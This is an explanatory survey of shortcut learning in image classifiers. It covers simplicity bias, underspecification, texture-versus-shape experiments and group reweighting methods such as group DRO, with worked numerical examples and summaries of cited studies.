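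In one experiment, researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs, so that a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional architectures learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The harder feature was therefore learnable, but the networks didn't learn it when an easier one was present.

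Networks can also rely on a simple feature even when more accurate ones are available. In another test, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks one simple feature that could predict 95% of labels and many seven-band features that could each predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They got at least 98% of their training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the ones that the simple feature couldn't predict. Without the simple feature, the networks scored 100% on new examples.

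*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can make a model do worse on one group than another, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model. If so, training on equal numbers of faces from each group would not guarantee equal error rates.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later, or why it would prefer one linear feature to another.

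LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) partly answer the first objection in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example in their model has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match, so neither coordinate alone helps predict it. The third coordinate is a shortcut that disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained with standard SGD on batches of fresh examples.

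The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It soon becomes so confident on examples where the shortcut and the core feature agree that it learns little more from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on these examples and 0% on those where the two features conflict, even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

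The full proof requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. In a simulation with 100 coordinates and 10% conflicting examples, the shortcut still dominated. With larger shares, some of the network's units began to learn the core feature at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified single-unit version, lowering the share of conflicting examples from 5% to 1% makes the core feature grow about a third as fast. The theory therefore somewhat supports balancing. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that discarding agreeing examples raises λ, which should slow the network's early learning of the shortcut.

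Batch size may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats training examples as players in a game, each pushing the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature. In their model, computing each step from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features. Smaller batches also reduced the bias in experiments on coloured digits. Adding random noise to the pictures increased it, even though the noise carried no information about the label, so some kinds of augmentation could increase reliance on a shortcut. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains in batches, though very large ones, and still learns the shortcut.

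These theorems all give conditions sufficient for a simple model to favor a shortcut. They do not show that the same mechanism operates in a network with millions of weights, or predict by how many percentage points it reduces accuracy. The experiments also rely on unnatural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier demonstrations used pictures like the joined digits and photographs because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in an ordinary picture.

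### When the data leave the choice open

With p = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.3) all classify every training and held-back example correctly. Which weights the classifier learns must therefore depend on something other than the data, which can be as arbitrary as the starting weights. Every step of training moves the weights along the direction (1, 3). If training stops when the margins reach 1, a classifier that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.1, 0.3) and gets every conflicting example wrong, while one that starts at (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1, 0) and gets them all right. The two have the same loss on every training example throughout training.

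D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on data held back from training. To show this in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

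D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in medical models. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on pictures from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test. Among ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied somewhat more than chance would easily explain, though they call that result exploratory.

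Every copy shared the same training pictures and architecture, so neither caused these differences. The variation also makes remedies harder to compare. If a team trains one network before changing its data and one after, any difference between the two may be due to the seed. Because copies vary, a team can also train several and keep the one that does best on a test of the shortcut.

### Where the example is too optimistic

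A single conflicting example was enough to repair the two-feature classifier because the core feature was equally clear in every example and there were no other features to learn from. If the core feature is only 0.2y in some of the agreeing examples, like a cow half hidden by a fence, but is clear in the one conflicting example, it still always has the right sign. However, a classifier that used it alone would need weights of (5, 0) to give the half-hidden cows a margin of 1. Using the shortcut as well allows much smaller weights, and the maximum-margin weights are about (1.67, 0.22). These misclassify a new conflicting example with a half-hidden cow, which scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

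Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. On handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, and they suspect this is because large collections contain more hard cases. Small weights on the core feature are therefore enough to fit the few conflicting examples, and the shortcut can fit the rest. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the conflicting examples using only the core feature, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples the same way. For a shortcut of size 1, they prove that the weight on it lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The weight is therefore at least 0.6 if r is 0.04, and at most zero if r is 1.

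Copying the clear conflicting example a thousand times would not change the maximum-margin solution here, because the requirements would stay the same. Adding one conflicting example with a half-hidden cow would move the solution to (5, 0). The variety of the rare examples can therefore matter more than their number. Nagarajan and colleagues also show that, in the class of easy tasks they study, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut when neither skew is present, so removing both skews from the data would fully remove the bias in those tasks.

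A more serious problem is that a network can memorise the rare examples. Suppose the conflicting training example also has an accidental detail, such as an oddly shaped cloud, represented by a third feature that is 10 for that example and 0 for all the others. The maximum-margin weights are then about (0.13, 0.29, 0.17). The classifier gets the training example right because of the cloud, but a new conflicting example without the cloud scores −0.74, almost as bad as if training had included no conflicting examples. Any value above about 2.1 for the third feature would lead to the same mistake.

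Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result and attribute it to the standard loss. In their main simulation, each of 1,000 training examples had a perfect core feature, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. A linear classifier learned to classify every training example correctly. On new examples, it scored about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not fix this. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of weights, a common explanation for memorisation, was not the cause.

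The theorem requires few conflicting examples, many random numbers and a large shortcut, but it does not give the constants needed to check whether a real dataset meets these conditions. It also suggests that reweighting and discarding data may have different effects. Giving conflicting examples more weight leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, whereas discarding agreeing examples can change it. The model may then memorise the smaller set that remains. Both methods have been tested on bird and face photographs.

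Puli and colleagues' own remedy changes the objective. Their losses penalise margins that are too large as well as ones that are too small, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. A shortcut gives agreeing examples larger margins than conflicting ones, so these losses penalise relying on it. They prove that in their simulated task, a classifier with equal margins on every example uses only the core feature if there are fewer features than examples. That condition matters because in the example with the cloud, every training example already has a margin of exactly 1, and the classifier still uses the shortcut.

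Image networks usually have far more weights than training pictures, so the guarantee does not cover them, but the new losses helped in practice. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair, the four new losses raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, averaged over only two runs. With the ordinary loss, adjusting the learning rate and the penalty on large weights changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so a comparison between losses is fair only if they are tuned equally.

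The core feature may also be unreliable. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time and the shortcut is wrong 5% of the time, independently. When the two disagree, the shortcut is right in 68% of cases, so even the best possible classifier will rely on the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor's judgement may draw on information that is not in the picture, so the marks improve predictions on the training data.

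Setting p to 0.5 still removes the shortcut in this case, but accuracy on data like the original falls from 95% to 90%. The pneumonia detectors' internal scores also fell after balancing.

Balancing a known shortcut can also backfire by making the classifier depend more heavily on another that nobody has noticed. Suppose the data also contain an unnoticed shortcut of size 2, and both shortcuts always agree with the label. The maximum-margin weights are about 0.07 on the intended feature, 0.21 on the known shortcut and 0.14 on the unnoticed one. If the unnoticed shortcut points the wrong way in a new example, the classifier still gets the example right, with a score of 0.43, because the known shortcut outweighs the unnoticed one. Perfectly balancing the known shortcut changes the weights to 0.2, 0 and 0.4, and the same example is then misclassified, with a score of −0.6.

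One advantage of changing the loss is that nobody has to name the shortcut. Puli and colleagues repeated their experiments without using group labels even to choose the training settings. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 57.5% with the ordinary loss and between 70.3% and 76.7% with theirs, but all four losses did better when the researchers tuned them with group labels.

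## Experiments that change images, their order or the task

In the theoretical models, a network's reliance on a shortcut depended on how often the shortcut agreed with the label and how easily the network could extract it. To test this on photographs, researchers need a feature they can alter in every training image without changing the architecture. Many have chosen surface texture, such as fur, feathers or brickwork, because software can repaint or blur a million existing photographs.

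Texture is an unusual shortcut because it is real evidence of what an object is. Grey, wrinkled skin is part of an elephant, unlike the grass under a cow. Texture fails as a guide only when it is missing, as in a pencil sketch, or misleading, as on a toy elephant made of cloth.

### A cat in elephant skin

A common view was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. They produced 1,280 combinations from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories,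 using only originals that all four test networks classified correctly.

The score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model names the shape in 30 pictures, the texture in 70 and something else in 100, its shape bias is 30%.

People took the same test in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The study involved 97 observers and 48,560 trials over nine experiments, but only ten people took the main conflict test. Those ten had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

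### Training on painted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture.

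They also trained networks that could use only patches 9 pixels wide. On ordinary ImageNet, the right category was among such a network's top five guesses for 70.0% of pictures, compared with only 10.0% on the stylised version. Stylising the pictures had evidently removed most of the local cues. Ordinary training may favour texture because tiny patches are enough to get most of the labels right.

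The next table shows how accuracy changed. The last column gives each network's score for locating objects in a different collection of photographs when used as part of a detector.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary pictures again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

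Training on stylised pictures alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points, while training on both kinds lowered it little or not at all. The network in the last row trained for longer than the one in the first, so its slight advantage on ImageNet may come from the extra training rather than from relying on shape. All the networks trained on stylised pictures started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which makes it less surprising that the one in the second row could still recognise ordinary photographs.

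### The data against the architecture

A network might be able to learn shapes but still learn textures more easily. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this by training networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The pictures and the architecture were the same in both cases.

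The cleanest of the three tests used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counted as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. The other two tests used photographs and are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much information about shape or texture survives in them.

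If networks learn shape this easily, something about ordinary ImageNet training must steer them towards texture. One cause is that standard training code crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and a crop of an elephant's flank has texture but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and it also rose in the three other architectures they tried.

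They then added one change after another to the training of a ResNet-50. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Distort colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Add noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
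| Apply the changes to more pictures | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Train three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The first two changes raised shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy, and they produced most of the improvement on sketches. The last two raised shape bias by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on ImageNet fell and accuracy on sketches did not improve.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures. Here the network also got better at recognising shapes. In the last row, it named the shape in 38.3% of all conflicting pictures, up from 11.7% in the first row, and the texture in 23.3%, down from 48.4%.

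Changing the task had a smaller effect. In one version, the researchers trained the network to predict how far each photograph had been rotated, then retrained only its final part to name objects. This gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. But the share of pictures in which it named the shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, so nearly all of the change came from naming textures less often.

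SimCLR trains a network to give similar representations to two copies of the same photograph, each altered by cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A network trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, while one trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%. The alterations, rather than the training objective, therefore seem to have raised SimCLR's score.

Architecture also had a modest effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the visual system of primates scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Later work suggests that changes to the model can have a larger effect. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) proposes raising shape bias by limiting how many units are active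 at once, and cites a transformer with 22 billion weights that came close to the human score.

For texture bias, Hermann and colleagues' results favour LeCun's claim that data matter more than the choice of a generic architecture. The strongest influence was augmentation, which engineers apply in the training code without changing the stored photographs. A team could therefore collect excellent photographs and still push its network towards texture by leaving the cropping at its usual setting.

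### Faults in the cue-conflict test

Later critics accept that networks often follow the texture in these pictures, but question what that means. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the design. The "texture" also includes colour and fragments of shape. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up far more of the picture than it would in real life. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

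An earlier experiment supports the objection about backgrounds. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background of the same pictures to white, so that a cat with elephant skin, for example, appeared against plain white. They then checked whether each network represented a picture as more similar to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 favoured shape in 2% of comparisons with the full background, but in slightly more than half with a white one. Transformers, including CLIP, reached 70–80%.

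Some of that preference may come from how the test lines up the pictures. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred shape, perhaps because two copies of the same outline in the same place share many pixels. But when Tartaglini and colleagues scattered the objects around the frame, all the networks still preferred shape on average.

The human score has problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means complete agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Someone who can't recognise the texture has little choice but to answer with the shape, so the 95.9% may partly reflect textures that were hard to recognise.

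Kim and colleagues also show that shape bias can mislead because it is a ratio. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. As they reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several networks, shape bias on the original test rose while accuracy on ImageNet fell. On Kim and colleagues' new test, the same networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures, and their preference for shape fell.

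### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid disrupts only the overall arrangement, because each square is large enough to contain whole parts of an object. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

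Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. This time people chose between written names, with an extra button for pictures they could not make out. The table gives the percentage of accuracy that remained.

| | Overall arrangement disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
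| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the squares of an image were shuffled. A network that relied mainly on texture should still classify these images well, because the texture inside each square is intact.

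The comparison between 80% and 28% is not quite fair because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, whereas shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. The researchers had also mostly chosen photographs that a ResNet-50 classified very confidently. Across all ImageNet categories, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of categories, but texture mattered more than it appeared to in the main experiment.

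Standard networks do tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape in the stylised pictures, but these results cast doubt on the broader claim that they recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. They seem to depend on small pieces of form, such as an eye or part of a wheel, and much less on how those pieces fit together. Many of Geirhos and colleagues' texture images contained such pieces, since for manufactured objects they often used photographs of many copies side by side. A network that detects parts of bottles would therefore respond to a "bottle texture" as well.

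Both studies found that training can greatly change what the same architecture relies on. In the suppression test, the modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score for disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%. That recipe combines stronger augmentation with longer training and other changes, so the improvement can't all be credited to the data. Newer training methods also don't guarantee an improvement, because EfficientNet and MobileNet used them and remained very sensitive to shuffling.

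The best cue also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images. The satellite networks relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and several of the medical ones relied heavily on colour. Fields and housing estates differ more in texture than in outline, so training a satellite classifier to rely more on shape would probably make it worse.

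### Pictures that mature like a baby's eyesight

All of these changes applied in the same way from the start of training to the end. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the pictures as training went on, in imitation of human sight between birth and the age of 25. They combined decades of measurements of people into three curves, which control how the software alters each picture:

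- Sharpness improves with age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula blurs with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels at a newborn's acuity of 20/600, and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.
- Contrast sensitivity improves too. The software splits the picture into waves of different widths, deletes those that are too faint for someone of that age to see, and puts the rest back together.
- Colour begins at grey and is mixed in gradually.

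The team tested three versions of this "developmental visual diet", which differ mainly in how long the immature stage lasts. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that favours accuracy reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%, while the balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 and an accuracy of 58.7%. The version that favours shape over accuracy reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range.

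Lu and colleagues tested the balanced diet on seven convolutional networks and two transformers, and it increased shape bias in all nine. They trained most of these architectures only once, but the increases were large.

Contrast was the most important of the three treatments. In the controlled comparisons, a network given only the contrast treatment had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together. Earlier work had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strong, broad waves in a picture carry the object's structure, while the faint ones carry mostly texture, so deleting the faint ones leaves the network little but structure to learn from.

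To test whether the order matters, another network was trained with the same alterations in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, its shape bias was clearly lower than that of the network trained in chronological order, and the pattern held over three training runs. Both networks saw the same distribution of altered pictures, so the order itself had an effect. This comparison does not separate the benefit of starting with poor pictures from the benefit of finishing with clear ones, since the shuffled network did neither.

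The diet also improved performance on a very different test of shape, in which the parts of a scene such as a forest or a market form the outline of an object such as a teapot. A network trained on ImageNet with the strongest version of the diet recognised 36.2% of the hidden shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. Networks trained on stylised pictures do well on the cue-conflict test, so this training may teach a network to ignore painted textures without teaching it to assemble a shape from scattered parts.

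### Poor pictures and uninformative textures

The diet makes early pictures worse and also makes texture less useful for predicting the label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, separated these two effects. They laid an artificial texture over small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The texture matched the photograph's category with probability p and otherwise belonged to another category. At p = 0.1 the texture carries no information about the label. At p = 0.75 it carries 1.7 bits, and at p = 1 it carries 3.3 bits, enough to identify the label every time.

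Training had two phases. In the first phase, p differed between networks, and one group trained on degraded pictures whose texture still predicted the label perfectly. In the second phase, every network trained on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the label. The table shows how often the networks named the object or followed the texture on test pictures where the two conflicted. The figures are averages over a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

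| First phase | Object, before second phase (%) | Texture, before second phase (%) | Object, after one pass of second phase (%) | Texture, after one pass of second phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| p = 0.75 | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| p = 1, degraded pictures | 0.0 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| p = 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Degrading the images had almost no effect when texture still predicted the label. Breaking the link between texture and label helped, but one pass of training on the second set of images erased most of the benefit, and after 48 passes every network classified by texture every time. These were weak classifiers, the best of which identified the object in only 30.5% of cases, and larger networks might retain what they had learned for longer.

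This seems to conflict with the developmental diet, whose effect survived many passes through clear photographs. A likely explanation is that real textures predict labels much less reliably than Park and colleagues' overlay, so clear photographs put less pressure on a network to switch cues. The diet also removes much of the texture in its early stages, whereas the degraded pictures kept a usable version of it. Nobody has tested this explanation by combining the two experiments. Still, a team that adapts a carefully trained network to a collection with a strong shortcut, such as X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of disease, can't assume that the earlier training will keep the network from relying on that shortcut.

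Architecture affected how much networks relied on texture in one task but made little difference in another. Park and colleagues first trained networks on handwritten digits with added textures that predicted the digit perfectly. When the texture and digit then conflicted, a small convolutional network named the right digit in 3.2% of cases and a small attention-based network in 48.0%. In a simpler task with four shapes and four textures, a small transformer and a small convolutional network both followed the texture in roughly nine out of ten conflicts.

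### Learning which pictures people find alike

Another approach keeps the same photographs but changes what the network has to learn from them. With category labels, all mistakes count equally, so a network that calls a lizard a plant does no worse than one that calls it a snake. People's similarity judgements contain more information. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two.

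*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared networks with people on this task and found that the training objective significantly affected their agreement, while architecture and the number of weights did not appear to. This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that augmentation mattered more than the objective, because they measured shape bias instead.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used the task to train networks. Representative human judgements are difficult and expensive to collect, so they first adjusted a large existing network, the teacher, to imitate judgements that other researchers had already gathered. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the limit of about 66.7% that any model could reach given how much people differ.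 It then assigned a probability to each possible answer for many triplets of ImageNet images, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

Before this training, one transformer represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed lizards near other animals. The training also improved the networks' accuracy at learning new categories from one labelled example each, in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Every network became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. The networks also did better on benchmarks that train on some kinds of an animal or object and test on others.

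These gains are broader than a higher shape bias alone would show, although the study did not isolate texture. The teacher was a large and capable network, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge rather than from the human judgements. Training on human judgements could also introduce human prejudices, as recruiters' scores did in the hiring systems. That risk is small for odd-one-out judgements about lizards and fruit, but would be larger for judgements about which faces belong together.

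### Whether a preference for shape helps

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape is more stable than texture under rain, snow or noise, so a network that uses shape should cope better. Consistent with this, training on ordinary and stylised pictures together reduced errors for 13 of 15 kinds of corruption, none of which appeared in training, and lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Lu and colleagues found larger gains. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, their balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. The blur result is less impressive because the balanced network's training images included blurred pictures, but they included no rain or snow.

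Both methods change more than shape bias, so the preference for shape may be a side effect and not the cause of the robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this by training on edge maps, which are line drawings that software makes from photographs. Training on edge maps also raised shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. Training on stylised pictures did, probably because their appearance varies so much.

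Robustness also depends on how the images are changed. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with higher shape bias usually did better on pictures in unfamiliar styles and worse on noisy ones. The improvement that Hermann and colleagues found on sketches is consistent with the first result. A sketch has almost no texture, so almost any network that learns to manage without texture should classify sketches better. This improvement is useful to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it is weak evidence that the network will handle fog or a new camera better.

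Strong shape bias often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 trained to favour shape had the right category among its top five guesses for 73.9% of pictures, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary one. Networks that favour texture are good at recognising brain coral but bad at recognising trolleybuses, whose sides may carry any advertisement. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as shape bias rose. On ecoset, however, the accuracy-favouring version of the developmental diet improved both accuracy and shape bias.

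Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these disagreements. On the original cue-conflict test, the more accurate networks tend to prefer texture when the comparison is among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but they tend to prefer shape when it is among different architectures trained in the same way. Kim and colleagues' new test has 6,000 pictures that present either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scores networks on each separately. On this test, more accurate networks recognised both cues better and also leaned towards shape.

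Someone training a network can make it rely less on texture by adding pictures in which texture is unreliable while keeping those in which it is informative. Training on both stylised and ordinary photographs did this with little loss of accuracy, and so did the colour distortion and blur in Hermann and colleagues' experiment. The cue-conflict score can help to check the result, but a team that needs its network to work in fog should also test it on pictures taken in fog.

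## Experiments that reweight known groups

Software can change the texture of a million photographs, but other shortcuts, such as the sex of the person in a portrait, are much harder to edit. If every training picture is labeled for the misleading attribute, researchers can instead change how much each picture counts in training. Most of these experiments use a few datasets whose shortcuts are known in advance.

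### Three collections with known shortcuts

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

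They also used the unaltered celebrity photographs in CelebA, where a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting blond hair. In the training set, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures show blond men.

The UrbanCars dataset, introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), has two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background, and the network must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each match the type of car in 95% of the pictures. Because the two vary independently, both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures, or 20 out of 8,000.

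### Discarding pictures or weighting them

Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the pictures but multiplies each one's loss by a weight. For N pictures in G groups, a picture from a group of size n gets this weight:

weight = N ÷ (G × n)

Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures in four groups.

| Group | Pictures | Weight | Pictures left after subsampling |
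|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |

Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list these counts. With these weights, every group counts as much as 1,199 ordinary pictures. Subsampling achieves the same balance with 224 pictures. In UrbanCars, which has eight groups, the rarest pictures would get a weight of 100, and subsampling would leave 80 of the 8,000 pictures.

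There are theoretical reasons to expect discarding data to work, even when it removes 95% of the training set. In the linear models described earlier, discarding pictures can change the maximum-margin solution, while reweighting them can't. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise the groups can reduce a linear classifier's worst-group error when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

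Engineers often implement reweighting by drawing from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, the network then sees each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land. That gives it many chances to memorise those 56 pictures, as the linear classifier memorised the oddly shaped cloud.

### Training on the worst group

Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

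minimise max over g of (average loss in group g)

Their algorithm gives each group a share q of the total weight, with equal shares at the start, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training picture and compute its loss.
2. Multiply its group's share by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that picture, in proportion to its group's share.

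If η is 0.1 and one of four groups has a constant loss of 2 while the others stay at 0.1, that group's share of the weight rises from 25% to 69% after ten pictures from each group. Group DRO changes the objective from the average loss to the highest group loss, but it does so by changing how much each picture counts, so it falls somewhere between a data intervention and a change of task.

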